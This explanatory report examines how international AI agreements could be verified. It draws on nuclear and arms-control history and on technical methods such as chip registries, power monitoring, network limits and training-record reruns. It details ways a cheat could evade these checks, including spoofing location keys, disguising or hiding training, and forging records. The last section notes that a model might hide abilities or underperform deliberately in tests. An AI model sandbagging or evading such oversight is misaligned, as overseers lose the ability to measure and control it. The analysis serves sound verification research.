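The time limits roughly match how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA assumes a worst case in which the state has already built the secret plants it needs, practised with dummy components and tested the rest of the bomb.

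The agency's quantities are less cautious. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the agency's figure, and Baker mentions critics who think a bomb might need only an eighth to a half of the official amounts. Moore points out that if the agency also adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is short of money, so any change would be politically difficult. The uranium figures have not changed since 1980.

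For the most sensitive material, the agency wants at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion. It can achieve this without measuring every container, provided nobody knows in advance which ones the inspectors will pick. For example, a state might want to take 8 kg of plutonium from a store of 200 cans that hold 2 kg each.

| How the state takes 8 kg | Cans to check for a 90% chance of picking an affected one | Shortfall the check must be able to detect |
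|---|---|---|
| Empties 4 cans | 87 | All of the plutonium |
| Takes half of the plutonium from 8 cans | 50 | Half |
| Takes 40 g from every can | 1 | 2% |

Inspectors can catch the first method by quickly weighing many cans and the last by analysing a few very precisely, so they do both.

This verification is fairly cheap. Baker puts the agency's verification budget at about $150 million in 2022. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre, counts about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, which works out at roughly $50,000 per activity.

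The International Atomic Energy Agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. But the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, offer only some of their civilian facilities for inspection. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusions for these five states covered only material in "selected facilities". The agency has therefore never applied full safeguards in the two countries that matter most for AI.

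### Iraq's secret programme

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections, but during the 1980s it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings next to those the inspectors visited. Inspectors learned how far the programme had advanced only after an American-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991.

The safeguards agreements of the time covered declared facilities and gave inspectors little power to look for undeclared ones. Baker lists the reasons experts give for this gap. The negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants. They also thought that few countries could build every stage of nuclear production themselves, that governments would never let inspectors go wherever they liked, and that inspectors had no good way to search for hidden sites. The first assumption proved wrong in Iraq, and the others became less true as technology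 spread and governments got used to inspections.

After 1991 the agency began using powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples. Handling uranium scatters tiny particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a further agreement with each state. States that adopt it must also report activities such as making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit these sites at 24 hours' notice and ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country.

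Inspectors still need to know where to look. Baker thinks tips from national intelligence agencies are irreplaceable, because the IAEA does not run a comprehensive search of its own. The agency's analysts do check each state's reports against inspection results and outside information such as satellite images, news and trade records (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). For example, Syria told the agency that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. Several years after Israel bombed and destroyed a building in Syria, the agency used this discrepancy when it concluded that the building had very likely been a secret reactor.

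No state is publicly known to have built a nuclear weapon while it belonged to the NPT, and Baker found no known attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards. Iraq came close after invading Kuwait in 1990, when it began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring, but the Gulf War interrupted the work. Iraq, Libya and Syria all relied mainly on secret facilities, perhaps because the IAEA monitored the declared ones so well.

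The Additional Protocol has a good record but has rarely been tested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while applying it, and inspectors found traces of undeclared nuclear work there. Clearing a state can also take years. Of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol in force in 2021, 60 were still waiting for the International Atomic Energy Agency to conclude that they had no undeclared material or activities. Once the agency reaches that conclusion, it can relax its checks at declared sites, a stage that Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) call integrated safeguards. AI companies might accept intrusive checks more readily if a good record earned them fewer inspections later.

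### How the United States and Russia counted weapons

In 1972 the Soviet Union refused inspections because it feared spying. Its first agreements with the United States to limit missiles therefore relied on national technical means, such as satellites, which a state can use without the other side's permission. These were enough to count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile.

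The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 introduced on-site inspections. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. To check that a factory was no longer producing them, each country could send 30 inspectors to live beside a missile plant in the other. The inspectors measured or X-rayed anything leaving the plant that was large enough to hold a banned missile, but they never went inside. The American plant, in Utah, belonged to a private company.

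The SS-20, a banned Soviet missile, looked identical from the outside to the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how experts solved this problem with a neutron detector. The two missiles carried different warheads, which gave off different patterns of radiation, so inspectors could tell them apart without dismantling either one.

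The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) extended inspections to long-range weapons in 1991. Its successor, New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year, each side told the other how many weapons it had and where they were. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and each side reported when it moved or destroyed one. These details made lying harder, because a single visit to a base could show that Russia's declaration for that base was false. If Russia had declared only a national total, the United States would have needed to know about most Russian bases to disprove it.

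Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and their hosts opened its front end and placed a soft cover over the warheads. The inspectors could then count the warheads without seeing their design.

Suppose one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner had declared, and inspectors counted the warheads on ten randomly chosen missiles each year. They would have a 65% chance of finding a violation in the first year and an 88% chance within two years. Those odds are good enough for large arsenals, because adding warheads to a few missiles would hardly change the military balance, but they would be poor if a single hidden weapon could decide a war.

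Baker finds only one accusation of serious secret cheating under the INF Treaty, START and New START. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. Inspections under that treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States had to detect the missile by other means.

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but this would not have restored inspections. A full replacement would also have to deal with China, which New START did not cover. Fujimoto and Benz note that American planners expect to face two major nuclear rivals by 2030.

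### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned these weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, tens of thousands of people came to work on it, many of them for Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, with no inspections to prove them wrong.

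In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. The Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale for almost two decades.

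Governments later spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheats and might expose companies' secrets. Biology is harder to inspect than plutonium. The convention allows research on dangerous germs for peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory is breaking the rules can depend on what its staff intend. The amount of material also proves little, because a tiny sample can grow into a large stock.

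Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. The Alva Myrdal Centre puts the number of inspectors at around 100. The centre compared 99 ways of checking compliance across 33 treaties and expects an AI treaty to need a mixture of existing approaches.

### The Baruch Plan and the long road after it

In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its government proposed to give them up. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal wanted countries to hand over their nuclear technology to an international body. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), this body would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee relied on openness and cooperation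 rather than immediate punishment.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He warned the delegates that they faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, with no country able to veto it, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied within days with Andrei Gromyko's plan to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and settle the controls afterwards, so each side was asking the other to take the greater risk at the start.

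Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, and distrust between them had been growing since early 1945. The Soviet Union had sped up its bomb project after Hiroshima. By mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control. According to research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Soviet leaders also saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. A Chinese state-backed newspaper made much the same accusation against Amodei's proposed slowdown.

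*You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that the talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and that the United Nations dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952. President Eisenhower made a more modest offer in 1953, which *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) describes as sharing US nuclear technology "in exchange for the rest of the world foregoing the development of nuclear weapons". The later system grew in stages.

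| Year | Step | Years after the Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Governments found the IAEA | 11 |
| 1968 | The NPT opens for signature | 22 |
| 1972 | The IAEA publishes its standard agreement for safeguards on all of a state's nuclear material | 26 |
| 1987 | The United States and the Soviet Union agree to inspect each other's missile sites | 41 |
| 1997 | The Additional Protocol extends the search to undeclared sites | 51 |

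Two of these steps followed crises. Baker credits the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with persuading leaders to negotiate seriously, and Iraq's secret programme led to the Additional Protocol. AI negotiators could move faster by borrowing methods that took decades to develop. But if Amodei is right that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within a year, even a tenth of those 51 years, about five years, would be too long.

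The experts of 1946 also misunderstood the technology. According to Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, Lilienthal later admitted that atomic energy had not turned out as he and others expected. An AI treaty written today could be based on a similar misunderstanding, for instance if it limited only training when the main danger comes from how people run finished models.

### Chips compared with uranium and plutonium

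The nuclear comparison appeals to people who want a treaty because it offers a single scarce thing to track. *If you can't trust, then verify* bases the analogy on this, with chips in place of fissile material. Critics think AI is too varied for that. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy, by contrast, is a well-defined set of techniques that use specific materials. Some differences between AI and nuclear technology only make verification harder or easier, but others mean that a nuclear method no longer works and negotiators need another one.

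| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Degree |
| Ease of counting | Inspectors must weigh and sample material | Chips are separate objects | Degree, and easier for AI |
| Evidence of forbidden use | Radiation and particles | Power use and heat, which don't identify the task | Kind |
| Civilian use | Electricity, medicine and research | Much of the economy | Degree |
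| Private ownership | Some facilities | Most frontier developers and data centres | Degree |
| Copying | Impossible | Cheap once a model exists | Kind |
| Speed of change | Slow | Very fast | Degree |
| Agreement on the danger | Wide after Hiroshima | Disputed | Degree |

Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. Their production is more concentrated, although Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that China's investment in its own chip industry could erode that concentration. Random checks also work well on chips. If 1% of the chips in a data centre were dummies, an inspector who tested 230 at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one, whether the building held 10,000 chips or a million.

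But inspectors learn less from counting chips than from counting plutonium. If all the plutonium is still in its cans, none of it is in a bomb, whereas chips that never left their racks may have spent the past month training a forbidden model. The closest nuclear equivalent is an enrichment plant, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Inspectors there can test the uranium to see how far the operator has enriched it. A computation leaves no particles to test, so this part of nuclear verification has no direct counterpart in AI.

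Chips also become more dangerous the longer they run unnoticed. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored would need about four years to reach its training limit, but a larger group would get there sooner. At the same speed per chip, and with the IAEA's own time limits, inspectors would have to notice groups of these sizes:

| Time before inspectors notice | H100s needed to reach 10^24 operations |
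|---|---|
| 1 month | About 760 |
| 3 months | About 250 |
| 1 year | About 63 |

An AI treaty therefore can't have a single significant quantity like the IAEA's for plutonium. Negotiators would have to choose the number of chips and the time between inspections together. At 2025 prices, 63 H100s cost about $2 million, which many companies and every government could afford.

Model weights can be copied, which causes a deeper problem. The accounting equation can detect theft because plutonium taken from a plant shows up as a shortage, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and the accounts unchanged. Destruction is also harder to prove. American and Soviet inspectors could watch a crew cut up a missile, but no inspector can be sure that a company has deleted the last copy of a model. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, since a small stolen sample can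 be grown into a whole stockpile. An agreement would have to apply mainly before or during training, because afterwards there may be nothing scarce left to control.

Civilian use and private ownership make inspections more expensive but not impossible. The IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting the data centres that do the most intensive AI work would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less, assuming developers cannot get around the rules with ordinary consumer chips. Companies would probably worry more about losing trade secrets than about the cost. Baker reports that states had similar fears about the IAEA but accepted its inspectors, with precautions such as escorts and cameras that send no live pictures.

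AI is changing much faster than nuclear weapons did. Frontier training compute has been doubling about every six months, according to a figure Ansari cites. At that rate, the compute used in training runs would grow about 260,000-fold in the nine years that the United States and the Soviet Union took to negotiate START. New START took only about a year, though, because the negotiators already had a treaty to revise.

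People argue less about the danger of nuclear weapons than about the danger of AI, because atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI's accident risks are subtler and depend more on theory. The Hugging Face attack gave people something concrete to fear, but it did not cause destruction on that scale. Opinion could still change quickly after a disaster. Agreement about the danger wouldn't be enough on its own, since the Baruch Plan failed less than two years after Hiroshima.

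Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that once a country can survive a nuclear attack and strike back, more bombs add little military value, so rivals can accept equal limits without much fear. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops bringing a military advantage. If there is none, a government has more to gain by cheating on an AI treaty than it had by cheating on New START. This may be the most serious difference between nuclear and AI treaties, but nobody yet knows whether it exists. Chips, energy or the pace at which armies can absorb new technology might limit the advantage.

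### Which methods could carry over

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, argue that arms control isn't ready for AI. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, such as the neutron count that distinguished the two Soviet missiles. No comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will do harm. Researchers are trying to read a model's internal workings, but their methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

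Baker is more optimistic, partly because he asks an easier question. He asks whether inspectors could check compliance with rules on training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, and concludes that with enough preparation the difficulties would resemble those that nuclear inspectors overcame. This preparation includes developing secure ways to check what chips have done without exposing private data. These methods did not yet exist when he wrote.

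Both arguments can be right, and together they favour limiting compute, as MIRI's draft does, over capping ability, as Plan A does. Without the kind of test that Fujimoto and Benz say is missing, a cap on ability could end up like the Biological Weapons Convention, with each side suspecting the other of violations and neither able to prove anything.

Krawec looks at individual methods instead of the whole system. She examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and discusses three in detail:

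| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A database of news, research papers and other public information | A public database on models, chips and shipments | High feasibility |
| Voluntary reports from states | Extra disclosures by developers, for example of incidents and test results | Medium |
| A complete list of the nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low |

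Krawec gives hardware lists a low rating because no international body has the authority to demand them, even though companies already know what they own. Her ratings depend largely on how much permission each tool needs, and the tools that need the least would also be the least useful against a determined cheat. A public database can reveal a building site or a large order of chips, but it can't confirm what a company has deliberately left out of its reports. If inspectors could check hardware lists, the lists would be more useful than the other two tools combined.

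Baker advises starting with a limited system that governments can strengthen later. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and similar small facilities. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, but its organisation has already built most of a planned network of about 300 monitoring stations. The network does officially the kind of monitoring that a few American scientists did in Kazakhstan in 1986, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

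Starting early matters even more for AI because some of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that can securely record their own computing, and another four years to get enough into use. If the companies began in December 2026, the chips would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

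## How declared AI data centres could be checked

Inspectors could start checking the data centres that each country declares without waiting for new chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out what they would have to confirm there: that the chips did the work their owner reported, that this work accounts for all of the chips' time, and that the resulting models comply with the rules. Inspectors first need to know how many chips there are and who has them.

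### From the factory to the data centre

An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds several dozen large chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that fewer than 20 factories make advanced chips. In the most advanced factories, ASML's lithography machines print the circuits. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

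With so few producers, inspectors could check one company's figures against another's. For example, each Nvidia H200 carries six stacks of this memory. If the memory companies had supplied enough for 1.2 million H200s but Nvidia had registered only a million, inspectors would know that up to 200,000 chips might be missing. They could also find new factories by tracking sales of lithography machines. But Chinese factories make some AI chips with older machines, so the count would work only if China let inspectors into those factories too.

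After the wafers leave the factory, other companies cut them up and package the chips. This work is more spread out, so chips could go missing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes recording every transfer, so that the last recorded holder is responsible for any missing chips. Some chips on each wafer don't work, and inspectors would have to count those as well, or a factory could report good chips as scrap. Each finished chip has its own number. A registry would link that number to the chip's owner and record when the chip was sold or destroyed.

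The registry would work like the IAEA's accounts for plutonium. Suppose factories have shipped a million H100s, and the registry lists 990,000 in data centres and 4,000 destroyed. The missing 6,000 are 0.6% of the total, but at half their top speed they could perform 10^24 operations, the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about four days.

Chips already sold are harder to count. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that millions were in use and that nobody had kept a central record of them. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and what the owners chose to declare. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The people holding those chips would be reluctant to register them.

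At a data centre, inspectors would pick chips at random from the registry and ask to see them. In Shavit's description, the inspectors check each chip's number, read any records stored on it and look for signs of tampering. The chips sit in removable servers, so an owner who didn't want foreign inspectors in the building could send the servers to a neutral site instead. Between visits, cameras and jointly guarded exits would show whether anyone had moved chips in or out. Scher and Thiergart also suggest keeping AI chips away from military sites and ordinary computing, so that inspectors come across fewer unrelated secrets.

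### Location checks in 2026

Nvidia already runs something like a registry. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some overseas AI cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery. The results are meant for US Commerce Department audits. A treaty would need a system that both the US and Chinese governments could trust, and Chinese officials have little reason to trust one that an American company runs for the US government.

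Congress is considering a wider requirement, the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify the location of advanced chips through inspections, company statements or "pings". To ping a chip, a server sends it a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

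The key is the weak point, because someone who extracted it could put a copy in a machine near the server and move the real chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips are safe from a determined government. They estimate that a ping system would take two to four years to develop.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Even if Foster is right, a government's engineers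 might be able to defeat a system that is good enough to catch smugglers.

### Measuring power

Inspectors can't tell what chips are doing by counting them. One clue is the electric current a chip draws, which follows different patterns in training and inference. During training, the computer adjusts the model's weights after each step, and these adjustments are visible in the current.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. They used these to train software to distinguish training from inference and from work unrelated to AI. The software was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. An improved version of the software still detected at least 99% of the training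 under three of these disguises.

A cheating government might disguise prohibited work in a way that nobody had tested. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest recording the pattern of permitted work and investigating any departure from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on an H200 GPU hosted by the hardware firm Amodo. He hid 188 periods of training within ordinary inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

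As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published figures on how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training, so even a false-alarm rate from one chip is useful. But that rate is based on a single alarm, which is too few to estimate it well. At one alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, and did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to fool the monitor.

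The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor flagged idle chips and raised the alarm almost constantly, which inspectors would soon notice. A cheat could also secretly train a model while the inspectors made their recording, which would be much harder to spot. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recorded calibration data made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, without causing extra false alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to read the code while they made the recording, but could then rely on the sensor until the operator changed its software.

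Inspectors may not be able to put a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models using one meter for the whole facility instead, and finds that training is harder to detect from facility power than from chip power. A facility meter can still confirm that a data centre is switched off, which would be enough to check a complete halt, though such a halt would be very expensive.

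### Limiting and recording network traffic

Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips, as in the proposal for inference-only chips. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. During training, the groups would have to exchange gradients, which are lists of adjustments to the model's weights, and the slow connections would delay this exchange.

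Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and its gradients take up two bytes per parameter, or two terabytes for a full set. A connection that carries one megabyte a second could send the text of 100,000 tokens a second, but it would need 23 days to send one set of gradients, and training a large model takes many thousands of steps.

Inspectors would check this by examining the network equipment and using cameras to make sure nobody added a cable. They would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set this up within a year. One drawback is that the limits would also block some permitted uses, such as generating video. Another is that developers are finding ways to train models with less communication between chips.

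A group of 128 H100s running at half their top speed could reach the limit in MIRI's draft in about six months without any outside connection. The method therefore suits a higher limit or much smaller groups.

Another option is to let the data flow but record it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a device on a data centre's connection to the outside world to capture traffic for inspectors to check later. If a company claimed that its chips had spent the week serving customers, the record should contain matching traffic. The design is still only schematic. Baker and colleagues would also intercept data passing between chips, which could reveal much more about the work. But the strongest versions of that approach require new hardware beside the chips, and nobody has worked out how to prove from the data that the chips did only what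 their owner declared.

### Rerunning parts of a training record

Shavit's method gives inspectors stronger evidence because it requires a developer to show how it produced each model. The developer keeps a training record containing the data in the order it was used, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The developer gives the inspectors only a hash of the record, a short code calculated from it that changes if the record is altered even slightly. The developer therefore can't alter the record later without the inspectors noticing, and the inspectors can't work out its contents from the hash.

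Each chip's built-in software saves a hash of the weights in its memory at random times. When inspectors examine the chip, the developer must provide a record of the training that produced those weights. The inspectors then choose a few segments of the record. For each segment, a computer loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The comparison has to allow for some difference because small hardware errors accumulate. The inspectors learn only whether the segment passed.

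If 1% of the segments in a record are false and inspectors choose 300 at random, the chance that none of them is false is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. As with random checks on chips, the total number of segments hardly affects this result.

This assumes that the developer can't predict which segments the inspectors will choose, that the record covers everything the chips did, and that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If a false segment passes the rerun half the time, the chance of catching the developer drops to 78%.

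In a very large data centre, even 1% of the work is also too much to overlook. At half their top speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations a year, and 1% of that is 16 times the limit in MIRI's draft. If each segment represents the same amount of work, a developer could hide a training run of 10^24 operations by falsifying only about one segment in 1,600. Rerunning 300 segments would catch this only 17% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching it, inspectors would need to rerun about 4,700 segments. If the record contained a million segments, that would still be less than half a per cent of the work.

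Inspectors also need to examine enough chips to find one that took part in a forbidden run. Shavit calculates how many chips they would have to examine at a developer with 100,000 H100s to have a 90% chance of catching such a run within 30 days of its end.

| Training run to detect | Chips to inspect each year |
|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10^23 operations | 13,300 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 operations | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 operations | 771 |
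| 1.3 × 10^26 operations | 60 |

Larger training runs are easier to detect because they use more chips or keep them busy for longer. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could look for runs of around 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. He assumes that the world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that each inspector carries out 1,000 inspections a year. Enforcing MIRI's limit of 10^24 would take about ten times as many inspectors, or 2,300, which is still a small organisation compared with the industry it would oversee.

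The unsolved problem is that a developer might forge the training record, either by constructing a false one that leads to the same weights or by claiming that the weights were the random numbers from which training began. Shavit would prevent the second kind of forgery by making developers generate those starting numbers with an agreed method that inspectors can repeat. Committing to the data in advance would make other forgeries harder, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own data as it trains, so there may be no data to commit to beforehand. Shavit found no proven defence against a government willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training.

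Even honest records can understate the number of operations a training run takes. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations may actually take 1.5 × 10^25. A developer could falsely claim such repetition to hide other work, so inspectors would have to estimate how much repetition was plausible.

### Trusted equipment and neutral facilities

Shavit's reruns would need a computer that the developer trusts not to leak secrets and the inspectors trust not to fake the result. He proposes a small, jointly controlled data centre with no connection to the outside world. The developer would bring the original files, the computer would check whether they matched the hashes, and only the verdict would leave the building. *Verification for International AI Governance* also relies on such a facility.

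Building it would be difficult because each government would worry that the other had tampered with the chips. It would also need hardware similar enough to the developers' own to reproduce their training. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes American and Chinese researchers, explores how the two countries could cooperate on verification. Equipment that experts from both countries had designed and tested together would be much easier to trust.

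Secure hardware in each data centre could reduce the need for reruns. Nvidia's H100 already counts the operations it performs, but Ansari considers these counters easy to manipulate because they are meant for finding faults. He describes a proposal to add 10,000 small security circuits to each chip. The circuits would measure the chip's work against an approved allowance and take up less than 1% of its area.

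A secure processor could instead sit beside an existing chip, inside a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor would monitor the chip's instructions and data, compare them with the declared work and send inspectors a signed report. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version would take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. That is much shorter than the estimate Ansari cites for building security into new chips, partly because companies could keep their existing chips. But one hidden flaw in the processor could defeat the whole system. Ansari also cites a review that found no working prototypes of comparable measuring devices on chips.

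### What is ready and what access can replace

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to develop. The table compares their estimates with the progress made by the end of 2026.

| Method | What inspectors would learn | Estimated development time | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and chip counts | Which chips a site holds | Under 1 year | Nvidia's tool covers over 100,000 chips, but there is no international registry |
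| Location pings | Roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years | Congress is considering a requirement |
| Limits on network connections | Whether groups of chips can train together | Under 1 year | Existing equipment needs only small changes |
| Power monitoring against a recording | Whether work differs from what is permitted | Under 2 years | Kimpson has tested it on one chip |
| Partial reruns | Whether a training record is genuine | 1–5 years | Forgery is still a problem |
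| Secure processors that monitor chips | What a chip has done | 2–5 years | Still in development |

Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements very soon if they were alarmed enough to allow intrusive inspections. *Verification for International AI Governance* is more cautious, rating rules on the computing inside data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues fall between the two. They expect that a government could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, but think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could provide some assurance much sooner.

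These judgements differ mostly because the teams expect governments to allow different amounts of access. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that inspections must protect those secrets. It also assumes that developers will be able to spread training across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, limiting network connections, one of the quickest methods to introduce, would soon stop working.

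The teams agree that hardware checks need years of development, but they are not independent of one another. Aaron Scher also contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the paper by Baker and colleagues.

Physical access can replace much of the missing technology. Inspectors can count chips instead of relying on pings, and they can read the code instead of waiting for secure processors. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live at the data centre and have limited contact with their home country, to reduce their chances of passing on what they saw. This arrangement might satisfy a government that fears losing control of AI more than it fears spies. Otherwise, it faces the same conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control.

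Employees can also expose a false record. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. If 100 people know, the chance of at least one report is 87%, but if only ten know, it is 18%. A government would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower. Baker and colleagues therefore treat whistleblowers as one of several separate checks, so that a violator who gets past one still has to get past the others.

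Together, the methods available now could support a halt to large-scale training if governments let inspectors in. They are much less suitable for an agreement that lets companies keep training under detailed rules, because inspectors would have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training that uses the same chips in much the same way.

### Why a model's abilities are harder to check

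To check a limit on compute, inspectors only need to add up the operations used to build a model. Plan A's shared ceiling on ability would also require them to find out what the model can do.

Inspectors must first be sure that the model they test is the one customers use. Secure hardware could calculate a hash of the model's weights and code during the test and again when customers use it. But companies often adjust a model between testing and release, and even a tiny change produces a completely different hash. A secure record of every change could solve this, but would need better hardware. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, Nvidia's system for running code privately worked on only one chip at a time, while large models run on many. Inspectors would also have to protect the company's weights and keep their test questions secret, or the company could train the model to pass.

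Scher and Thiergart regard these as engineering problems, but they are much less confident that the tests measure the right thing. If a model explains how to make a dangerous virus, inspectors know it has that ability, but a poor answer doesn't prove that it lacks it. Inspectors may have asked the wrong question, the developer may have trained the model to hide the ability, or the model may be underperforming deliberately. Even if nothing was hidden during the test, users may later find a better way to ask or connect the model to tools that make it more capable. Inspectors could test more thoroughly by retraining the model themselves, but they would need much more access to it.

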